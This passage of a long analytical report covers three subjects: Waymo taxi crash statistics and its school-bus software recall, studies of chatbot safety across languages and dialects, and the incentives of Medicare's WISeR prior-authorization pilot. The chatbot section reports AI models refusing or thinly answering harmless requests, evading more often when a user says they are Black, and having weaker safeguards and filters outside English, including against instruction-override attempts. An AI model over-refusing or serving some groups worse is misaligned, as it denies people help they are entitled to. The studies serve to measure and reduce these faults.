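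The photographs also leave out some of the most dangerous situations. The researchers labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, which excludes a child stepping out from behind a parked car. Their results are a good reason for a company to test how well its cars detect children, but they do not measure how often those cars hit anyone.

### Waymo's crashes and human drivers'

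The best evidence for that is a comparison that Waymo itself publishes. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares the number of their crashes that injured someone with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts and account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes.

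| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Between vehicles (side, intersection and rear-end) | 641 | 115 | 82% | 78–85% |

Waymo does not count injured vehicle occupants separately, so the last row is the nearest equivalent. Rear-end collisions make up 88 of those 115 crashes and fell by only 48 per cent. Airbag figures suggest that people inside the taxis gained more than people in other cars. Crashes in which an airbag opened in the Waymo vehicle fell by 95 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for crashes in which one opened in any vehicle.

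On these numbers, protecting passengers has not put pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. The pedestrian estimate has also been stable. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison earlier, at 56.7 million miles, and reported reductions of 92 per cent for pedestrians and 82 per cent for cyclists.

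How safe driverless taxis appear depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers build this benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate, limited to passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, two vehicles have crashed in 200 miles, which is the same rate as one taxi that crashes after 100 miles. Counting the collision as one crash in 200 miles would make the human drivers look twice as safe as the taxi.

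Next they adjust for location. If a taxi drives half its miles in a district where people have 6 crashes per million miles and half where they have 2, its benchmark is 4, whatever the city's average. Finally, they raise the human injury figures because people do not report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without this last step, the human benchmark would be about 63 pedestrian injury crashes instead of 93, and Waymo's reduction would still be 89 per cent.

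Other problems with the benchmark are harder to correct. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. It also includes old cars, but Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its taxis had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars. Nobody has adjusted the benchmark for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the taxis drive only on city roads that the company has mapped. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths.

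Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. Its crash counts come from public federal reports, and journals have reviewed the method. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types at every company that reports to the government. It uses no mileage data, so it cannot measure how often the cars crash, but intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes, which fits Waymo's findings. The reduction in crashes that Waymo reports is so large that only a serious error in the benchmark would reverse it.

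### Age, disability and neighbourhood

Waymo breaks its results down by city, severity and type of crash, but not by the age or disability of the people hurt. The federal reports would be little help with that breakdown, because they record the worst injury in each crash but not how many people were injured.

The small number of crashes also makes it hard to compare safety between groups. Suppose children accounted for a tenth of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected from human drivers and for two of Waymo's seven. The reduction would then be 78 per cent for children and 94 per cent for adults, but the 95 per cent interval for children would run from 22 to 97 per cent. A company could be protecting children much less well than adults, or much better, without these statistics showing it. The same is true for wheelchair users and blind pedestrians, who are involved in even fewer crashes.

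Researchers could use Waymo's data to compare its safety in rich and poor neighbourhoods, at least for the more common types of crash. Waymo publishes the miles it drives in small areas of each city, the number of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas, and the zip codes of its own crashes, except for some months in 2025 when the federal form left them out. However, a larger percentage reduction in one district may mostly reflect a higher crash rate among human drivers there. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90 per cent lower than human drivers' in San Francisco but only 65 per cent lower in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rate was 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86.

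### The school bus failures

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi approached a stopped bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. The agency, which is the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October and thought there had probably been other such incidents.

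Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations in autumn 2025 in which Waymo's driverless taxis passed stopped school buses. In one, a taxi drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children travel to and from school. On 24 November, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration emailed the company to ask whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The taxis stayed on the road, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025).

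NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its software to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could wrongly classify a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and would then move the taxi on to let the bus through. As a result, taxis drove past school buses while children were getting off.

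Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and corrected it in every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. "Recall" is a legal term here, and no car had to go back to a workshop. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. A few days before the filing, it had said that the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

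The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the district had documented 23 in all, according to Education Week (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January. The second involved a bus on a special-needs route.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March. The query will also look for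 the cause of the later incidents, which may be a different fault. It is not a finding against the company.

Neither side's statement shows whether the fix helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished correcting it, and the query came almost a year after that. If there were 20 incidents in the first nine weeks and 30 in the next fifty, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly number would have fallen by almost three quarters. The summer holidays and the growth of Waymo's business would also skew the comparison, in opposite directions. Waymo's reply is weak evidence too, because the police can issue a citation only if someone has recorded the violation, and the first incident that the company traced to this fault did not lead to a citation. The November update was supposed to stop the violations, and it clearly did not.

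### A low average and a risk to children

Waymo's injury statistics don't include these incidents, because nobody was hurt. Even if the taxis had hit children, the overall figures might barely have changed. Suppose human drivers cause injuries at the same rate on every mile, and one mile in a thousand takes a taxi past a stopped school bus. If the taxi is five times as dangerous as a human driver on those miles and 80 per cent safer on all the others, its overall injury rate is still 79.5 per cent below the human one, even though children getting off a bus face five times the danger.

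Nobody has shown that this is the case. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before it decided on the recall. One of the four standards of equal safety is whether the taxis made children less safe than before. That depends on how often the taxis and human drivers each pass a stopped school bus illegally when they encounter one. The recall report gives neither rate, so Waymo's taxis may still pass buses illegally less often than human drivers do.

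A single software release gave the same fault to more than 3,000 taxis, whereas a human driver's bad habit is limited to that driver. A good correction can remove the fault from every taxi within days, which nobody could do with 3,000 people. Until a good correction is available, any affected taxi that meets a school bus may repeat the mistake.

This makes the district's request for a pause more reasonable than the averages suggest, although a pause would have put other people at more risk. Waymo's injury crash rate in Austin is 0.52 per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. If the pause had moved 10,000 miles of trips each school day to human-driven cars, there would have been about one extra injury crash every 37 school days. Most of the people hurt would not have been children at bus stops, so a city might refuse the pause if it only wanted to minimise injuries, but accept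 it if it gave priority to children.

After trouble around construction zones in 2026, Waymo restricted driving on freeways until it could find the causes, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026). It began to return to freeways on 25 June, after it had started updating the software. Waymo could have restricted driving on school bus routes in the same way during the hours when buses run. The January incidents suggest that the district was right not to rely on a software update alone.

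### What Waymo has to report

A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes of their driverless cars, including many trivial ones. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo reported, not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. But the order does not cover a taxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media, and the file it opened lists one media report and none from Waymo.

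The system works better after a collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. During an investigation, NHTSA can also demand information that companies don't have to report routinely, as it did in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about the school buses.

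Much of what NHTSA learns never reaches the public. The order has allowed companies to claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Companies also do not have to publish their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but outsiders cannot work out a crash rate for a competitor that does not. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public filing in the school bus case says "a majority" of incidents came after the fix but withholds the total.

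To find out whether the fix worked, an outside researcher would need the dates of all the incidents and the number of stopped buses the taxis met before and after it. Repeating the photograph study on a commercial car would require running the company's detection software, or at least testing a car on a track with adult- and child-sized dummies in good and bad light, and no company has to allow either. Austin's schools could document the violations because their buses carry cameras. A district without cameras would depend on Waymo's own monitoring, and Waymo does not have to publish the results.

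## Chatbot safety in different languages and dialects

A chatbot's overall safety score can hide poor protection for one group. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and this safety training relies heavily on English. The model may give harmful answers more often to people who write in other languages. It may also refuse their harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, a fault known as over-refusal, or answer them less fully.

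Deng and colleagues documented the first problem in a 2024 test, in which models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data, even when users had no bad intentions (cited in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026). The second problem is harder to measure, because a model that gives a thin answer in Thai may just be bad at Thai.

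### Separating safety training from language ability

To separate the effects of safety training from those of poor language ability, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared each model with a copy that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. The copy's Thai is about as good as the original's, so poor Thai gives neither an advantage. Any remaining difference should come from the safety training.

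Both versions answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about "killing" a process. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which answer was more helpful. The Safety Cost for a language is the share of comparisons that the copy wins, counting each tie as half a win. The Marginal Safety Cost is the difference between that share and the share for English.

Suppose the judge compares 100 pairs of answers in English, prefers the copy 30 times and the original 50 times, and declares 20 ties. The Safety Cost is 40 per cent; two equally helpful versions would score 50 per cent. If the copy wins 45 times in Korean and the original 35 times, again with 20 ties, the Safety Cost is 55 per cent and the Marginal Safety Cost is 15 points. The study's scoring also gives clear wins more weight than narrow ones.

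The study covered four open models, which anyone can download: Google's Gemma-3, Meta's Llama-3.3, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers took 100 requests from each of three test sets and used them in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, for a total of 1,800 test items. They also sent harmful requests to both versions and counted the unsafe answers. The averages below come from the published results, and the last two columns describe the original models, not the copies.

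| Model | Safety Cost, English | Safety Cost, other five | Marginal Safety Cost | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | 7.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | 6.7% | 7.0% |

The averages for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 are below 50 per cent, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version in every language. The positive gaps mean that version's advantage over the copy was smaller outside English. The harm was more obvious on the hardest of the three test sets, where Gemma-3 refused 22 per cent of the harmless requests in English, 33 per cent in Korean and 53 per cent in Vietnamese.

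Refusals explain only part of the gap. On an easier test set, Gemma-3 refused 1 per cent of requests in English and 6 per cent in Korean, but its Safety Cost was 7.5 per cent in English and 33 per cent in Korean. When both versions answered, the preferred answer usually had more practical detail or covered more of the question. Users are unlikely to notice this kind of loss, because the weaker answer still looks like a normal reply.

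### The double penalty and the exceptions

Yoon and colleagues also plotted each language's Safety Cost against its Safety Gain, the fall in unsafe answers from the copy to the original. The plot has four quadrants, based on whether a language's cost and gain are higher or lower than those of English. They say that most of the non-English languages are in the quadrant with a higher cost and a smaller gain, which they call the "double penalty" zone.

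In the published figures, 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language are in the zone: four for Gemma-3, three for Llama-3.3 and two for Qwen2.5. Gemma-3's four only just qualify. The percentages imply a test set of 315 harmful requests, and the gains in those four languages are only three to seven requests smaller than the gain in English. Thai on Qwen2.5 is in the zone even though the model gave fewer unsafe answers in Thai (3.2 per cent) than in English (6.7 per cent). The gain in Thai was smaller because the copy was also less harmful in Thai.

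Unlike the other models, Llama-3.3 has almost no average gap in cost, but it has the clearest gap in protection. It gave unsafe answers to 16.2 per cent of the harmful requests in Vietnamese, twice the English rate. The rate was 8.9 per cent in Thai, the only one of the five languages that the model officially supports.

Qwen3 had a lower Safety Cost outside English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that often fail to engage in other languages, which would make the low cost a sign of weaker protection. The Korean results fit this explanation, since unsafe answers rose to 10.2 per cent, but the Thai results do not, because the rate of unsafe answers was the same as in English while the Safety Cost was 12 points lower. The study is therefore better evidence of two separate problems, one in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 and the other in Llama-3.3, than of a general double penalty.

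### How reliable the comparison is

A model translated the requests, so awkward wording could have made answers in other languages worse. Native speakers rated the Korean and Chinese translations 4.8 out of 5 for faithfulness, but the study reports no such ratings for Arabic, Vietnamese or Thai. A model also judged the answers. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese checked about 100 comparisons, and when both the person and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 88 to 93 per cent of the time. A stronger judge model ranked the languages in the same order.

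Answer length was a bigger problem. Gemma-3's copy typically wrote shorter answers than the original in English but answers of about equal length in other languages, which may have made the original look especially good in English. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

The copies are also imperfect, because removing refusals can damage other abilities. On ordinary requests, which should not involve safety training, Qwen2.5's gap disappeared, as expected if safety training caused it. Gemma-3 still had a gap of 6.2 points, so up to a third of its original gap may be unrelated to safety.

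Yoon and colleagues also trained two small versions of Qwen3, one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages. The Safety Cost was 58 per cent in English and averaged 42 per cent in four other languages. This reproduces the pattern in the larger Qwen3 without relying on an altered copy. It does not test the opposite pattern in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, which is the study's main finding.

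All four models are also much less capable than the best current ones. The method needs a copy of the model that does not refuse requests, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

### Filters in African languages

Many chatbots use a separate filter model as a second safeguard, which reads the conversation and flags anything that breaks a policy. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as filters in ten African languages. They began with questions from a Google project in which 155 experts from six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, wrote about risks in their fields. GPT-5 turned the questions into rules suited to each country. Other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules, and Google Translate translated everything.

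The table gives F1 scores for five of the models. F1 combines the share of violations that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect filter scores 100.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
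| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

NeMoGuard and PolyGuard apply fixed categories of harm and cannot adapt to a country's own rules, which helps explain their low scores in English. The other three can take new rules, but they also lost considerable accuracy. DeepSeek-3.1, a general model not specialised for filtering, did best when everything was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues think large size partly protects accuracy, but this protection is unreliable, since the larger gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse than the smaller one.

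In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI gives results for 14 languages on a test of general knowledge, and notes that they do not directly measure how well the model classifies content. The UbuntuGuard scores show why this matters, because a filter can do well on general knowledge in a language and still misjudge a conversation in it.

The benchmark probably exaggerates some of the losses. Models wrote the conversations in English, which may have made the English versions unusually easy for other models to judge. Only four of the ten languages had a native speaker to check translations, and each speaker read just 20 examples. Nyanja had the highest error rate, 44 per cent when everything was translated, but only 39 test conversations. Still, the losses are large for so many models that bad translation is unlikely to fully explain them.

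### Judging wording or conduct

A filter that classifies messages by their words rather than their purpose can block harmless messages and miss harmful ones. A slur can be an insult from an outsider or a sign of affection between friends. A request that a child keep a secret contains no offensive words, but it may come from a predator or from a sister planning a surprise party.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on two kinds of sentence. Some were harmless but shared features with hate speech, for example because they quoted an insult to condemn it. Others were hateful without any slur or swear word. The table shows results for the three most advanced filters in English and in the two languages they handled worst.

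| Filter | Error | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, small | Harmless flagged | 41% | 43% | 23% |
| | Hate missed | 15% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | Harmless flagged | 26% | 29% | 20% |
| | Hate missed | 9% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard | Harmless flagged | 61% | 69% | 57% |
| | Hate missed | 1% | 16% | 40% |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. Arabic speakers who relied on it would have more of their harmless speech blocked and less protection from hate. All three filters flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, so an audit of false positives alone would make Hindi speakers look the best treated, even though PolyGuard missed the most hate in Hindi.

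The larger Qwen3Guard filter was much better than the smaller one at telling hateful sentences from non-hateful ones in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi. At the setting tested, it missed more hate than the smaller filter in both Arabic and Hindi. An operator that switched to the larger filter would reduce the average error but fail the standard that no group should become less safe.

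Native speakers reliably told the same sentences apart in almost every language, and 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language did worse than they did. This supports the claim that current filters rely on wording. The further claim that filters designed to recognise conduct would serve languages more evenly is untested. All three researchers run or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops such filters, and they disclose this interest. The guard models were also tested outside their main use, which is judging requests to a chatbot.

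### A stated identity and a dialect

Differences arise within English as well. In 2019 work cited by Sabadin and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked whether chatbots react to a dialect the same way they react to a stated identity. They had two open models complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia under several conditions. In three, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In two others, the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. A control used standard English and gave no identity.

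One of the models never refused. The other, a smaller version of Gemma-3, failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times across all conditions, but only 38 of these were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as requests for the full text. There were 630 evasions when the user claimed to be Black, and an average of about 420 for each of the other two stated identities. African American English led to 116, the control to 95 and Singlish to 16.

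Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity triggers safeguards that writing in dialect does not. Their control undermines this conclusion for African American English, which led to slightly more evasions than standard English. Evasions differed much more between prompts with and without a personal introduction, but the introduction may simply have made an unfinished sentence look like a mistake. That would not explain why "Black" produced 50% more evasions than the other two identities, which is the study's most worrying result.

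Dialect also made the answers slightly more negative about their subjects, by 0.016 for Singlish and 0.006 for African American English on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers represented each dialect with a single instruction that they had refined with a model's help, and no native speakers wrote it. People who speak these dialects might get different results.

### What laboratories and governments publish

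Developers describe a new model's abilities and risks in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that "output quality varies by language". It lists two multilingual tests, GMMLU and MILU, among its measures of the model's capabilities. According to its summary of the safety tests, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

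Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. These results are encouraging, but overall figures reveal little about how a model performs in a less widely used language. If 95 per cent of test requests were in English and the model refused 1 per cent of them, it could refuse 11 per cent of those in other languages and still have an overall refusal rate of 1.5 per cent.

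*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of AI safety in different languages by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They gave two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, about 700 prompts in each of ten languages. Human reviewers' verdicts on the answers overrode those of a model used as a judge.

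Answers in the other languages were acceptable less often than answers in English, but the gap was generally no more than 10 to 15 per cent. It affected Mandarin and Japanese as well as languages with less training data, such as Kiswahili. Protection was weakest against attempts to override the model's instructions and strongest against requests to violate copyright and similar rights. In five languages, some answers began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful information.

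The institutes mainly wanted to develop a common method, and they ran most tests only once, with few reviewers. They also did not say which model produced which results. A Kenyan ministry choosing a chatbot could learn from the exercise how to test one in Kiswahili, but not which of the two models was safer.

### Who pays for small languages

Comparing a filter's error rates across languages requires many test cases in each language. If a filter makes errors in 10 per cent of cases in most languages, Sabadin and colleagues calculate that an auditor needs about 200 cases per language to have a good chance of detecting one with a 20 per cent error rate, and about 800 to detect one with 15 per cent. Smaller tests can also show disparities that do not exist. With ten languages, 100 cases in each and a true error rate of 10 per cent everywhere, the highest and lowest measured error rates will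 differ by 9 percentage points on average through chance alone.

These numbers apply separately to each kind of harm and each kind of error. Covering the joint exercise's five kinds of harm and both kinds of error would take 2,000 cases per language at the lower figure and 8,000 at the higher one, preferably written by native speakers. The work is the same however many people speak the language. If the work cost €200,000, that would be a fifth of a cent per speaker for a language with 100 million speakers and €1 for one with 200,000.

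A developer earns less from users with low incomes, whether it sells subscriptions or sponsored answers, so it has the weakest commercial reason to pay for safety work in languages whose speakers are few and poor. Governments have a reason to protect their own residents, and the joint exercise drew on the participating institutes for translation and review. But a government may not pay for every language in its country, and much of the existing research relies on volunteers. They checked the translations for UbuntuGuard and the judge's decisions for Yoon and colleagues.

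Regulators could shift the cost of testing to companies. EU and British online safety laws already require risk assessments, and Sabadin and colleagues want these to report performance in each language a service's users speak. This would give companies a reason to find weak spots, but if the rule applied only to languages a company officially supports, its cheapest response might be to stop supporting those with few speakers.

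It is also unclear which remedies the money should fund. The cheapest one that anyone has measured is to keep a filter's rules in English when the conversation is in another language. In the UbuntuGuard tests, English rules worked better than translated ones for 11 of the 15 models. They raised the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score from 52 to 81 but lowered the score of another filter, DynaGuard, from 75 to 68. Some of the benefit may come from avoiding bad translations of the rules, in which case a good translator would help as much.

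Larger filters helped in most languages but did little for Arabic and Hindi. Training in a language doesn't guarantee protection either, since PolyGuard's training included both. Llama-3.3's better protection in Thai suggests that deliberate support can work, though this is one language in one model. Yoon and colleagues recommend that developers report Safety Cost by language, and Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to human reviewers who speak the language, but neither group measured the effect of its recommendation. None of these studies added safety examples written by native speakers of a neglected language to a model's training and then measured both harmful answers and needless refusals. They therefore don't show how much protection a developer could gain by paying for such examples.

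## Medicare reviewers paid from the savings

In six US states, technology companies that review certain treatments for Medicare earn a fee only when they deny one. The government deliberately created this conflict of interest to cut spending on care it thinks patients do not need. By contrast, a chatbot developer saves money when it neglects a small language, but nobody pays it for giving harmful answers.

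### How the pilot works

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In its traditional form, Original Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Patients can instead join Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Those insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get approval before treating the patient. Original Medicare has required it for only a few services, such as regular ambulance trips.

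WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, extends prior authorization to 13 more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started the pilot on 1 January 2026 and plans to run it through 2031. The services include steroid injections into the spine, nerve-stimulating implants, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS excludes emergency care and any service that would put patients at substantial risk if it were delayed.

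One company handles each state. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. The doctor sends a request with the patient's medical records. The company should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.
2. The company approves or denies the request under Medicare's existing coverage rules. An approval lasts 120 days.
3. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians.
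4. The doctor can also go ahead with the treatment and bill Medicare, which will refuse to pay. Only then can the doctor or patient file a formal appeal.

A doctor who skips prior authorization can treat the patient straight away, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

CMS looked for companies that use artificial intelligence, but the guide says only that they should use "enhanced technology" together with clinicians. The software might just sort documents, or it might recommend denials, which would be much riskier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked CMS for any tests of the software's accuracy, bias or tendency to invent facts. EFF's list of the records it has received includes no such tests.

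The best clue to the software's role comes from Texas, where 62 per cent of requests were approved at first and 84 per cent after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in EFF's lawsuit and reported by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). If the first figure describes the software's recommendations, clinicians approved 58 per cent of the requests it had not cleared, so they were not simply accepting its output. If it describes decisions already sent to doctors, many patients received denials that the company later reversed.

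### The fee for a denial

The guide gives the fee for each denied request as a product of four numbers:

fee = average payment × (1 − earlier denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

The average payment is what Medicare typically paid in that area over the previous 12 months for the service and most other care billed with it on the same day, excluding the patient's share. The earlier denial rate is the share of bills for the service that Medicare's ordinary contractors in that state refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS deducts it because Medicare would have saved that money anyway. The quality multiplier is 100 per cent for a company that earns at least 85 per cent of the available quality points, 95 per cent for one that earns 60 to 84 per cent, and 90 per cent for any lower score.

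For a service with an average payment of $5,000 and an earlier denial rate of 4 per cent, the fee is $5,000 × 0.96 × 0.25 = $1,200. A company with the worst possible quality score would still receive $1,080.

The ordinary contractors are private insurers that process Original Medicare's bills. CMS pays them the cost of their reviews, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. They gain nothing from a denial, but they also have little financial reason to look hard for waste. Medicare already pays some auditors a share of the overpayments they recover, but those auditors check bills after the patient has been treated and Medicare has paid, while a WISeR company can deny a request before treatment starts.

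### What a wrongful denial earns

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every denial, and CMS audits the companies' decisions. A company loses its fee if an appeal succeeds, or if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval. It can earn only one fee per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits, and it must pay for each new review. CMS can also withhold payments or expel a company from the pilot.

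The threat of losing the fee matters more if patients and doctors often challenge denials. In Medicare Advantage, the nearest comparison, patients and doctors appealed about 12 per cent of prior authorization denials in 2023, according to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*. The plans overturned 81 per cent of appealed denials in 2024, according to the health magazine POZ.

Suppose a WISeR company wrongly denies procedures with an average payment of $5,000. Ignoring the deduction for earlier denials, it could earn an average fee of $1,250 per denial. If challenges are as frequent and as successful as in Medicare Advantage, the company would lose 9.7 per cent of these fees and keep an average of $1,128 per wrongful denial. The worst quality score would reduce that to $1,016.

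The true figure may be much lower, because people with a strong case are more likely to challenge a denial. In 2022, the health department's inspector general found that 13 per cent of the requests Medicare Advantage plans had denied met Medicare's rules (the false discovery rate). If every successful appeal came from this group, patients and doctors would have overturned about three quarters of the wrongful denials, and the average fee in the example would fall to $315. This assumption is optimistic because the figures come from different years and some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends new records.

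WISeR allows a denied request to be resubmitted any number of times before treatment, but a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has performed the procedure and Medicare has refused the bill. A patient who gives up on the treatment therefore can't appeal.

In every version of the example, a wrongful denial earns more on average than a correct approval. Taking back the fee only puts the company where it would have been had it approved the request, apart from the cost of the extra reviews. To make wrongful denials unprofitable, CMS would have to add a penalty of about $420 per reversed denial if challenges overturned three quarters of wrongful denials, or about $11,600 if they overturned only 9.7 per cent.

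Quality scores are a stronger threat than the example suggests, because they affect all of a company's fees for the quarter. A company with 1,000 equally valuable denials that dropped from the top band to the bottom would lose the equivalent of the fees on 100 denials. It would still earn more overall if the conduct that lowered its score had also produced more than 111 extra denials that were not overturned.

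Two other rules weaken the safeguards. If a doctor waits more than 120 days after a denial to ask again, CMS treats the request as new, and the company keeps the first fee even if it approves the second request. The companies also exempt from review any doctor who has made at least 10 requests with at least 90 per cent successful, and they earn nothing from exempt doctors. For a doctor with exactly 10 requests, two denials that stand are enough to prevent the exemption. Nobody has shown that a company has exploited either rule.

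### Backlogs, missing letters and denials

EFF sued CMS for the pilot's records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In a survey about the Ohio company, a medical provider described watching three patients cry at the bedside while they waited for a decision on a procedure to repair fractured vertebrae.

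A second batch, released on 27 October, contains letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies within three months of the launch. The table follows Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Company and state | What CMS complained of | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
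| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters to doctors or patients, as of 27 February | Blamed technical faults and a rushed start; said it met deadlines as of 28 February |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions", 17 March | None in the release |
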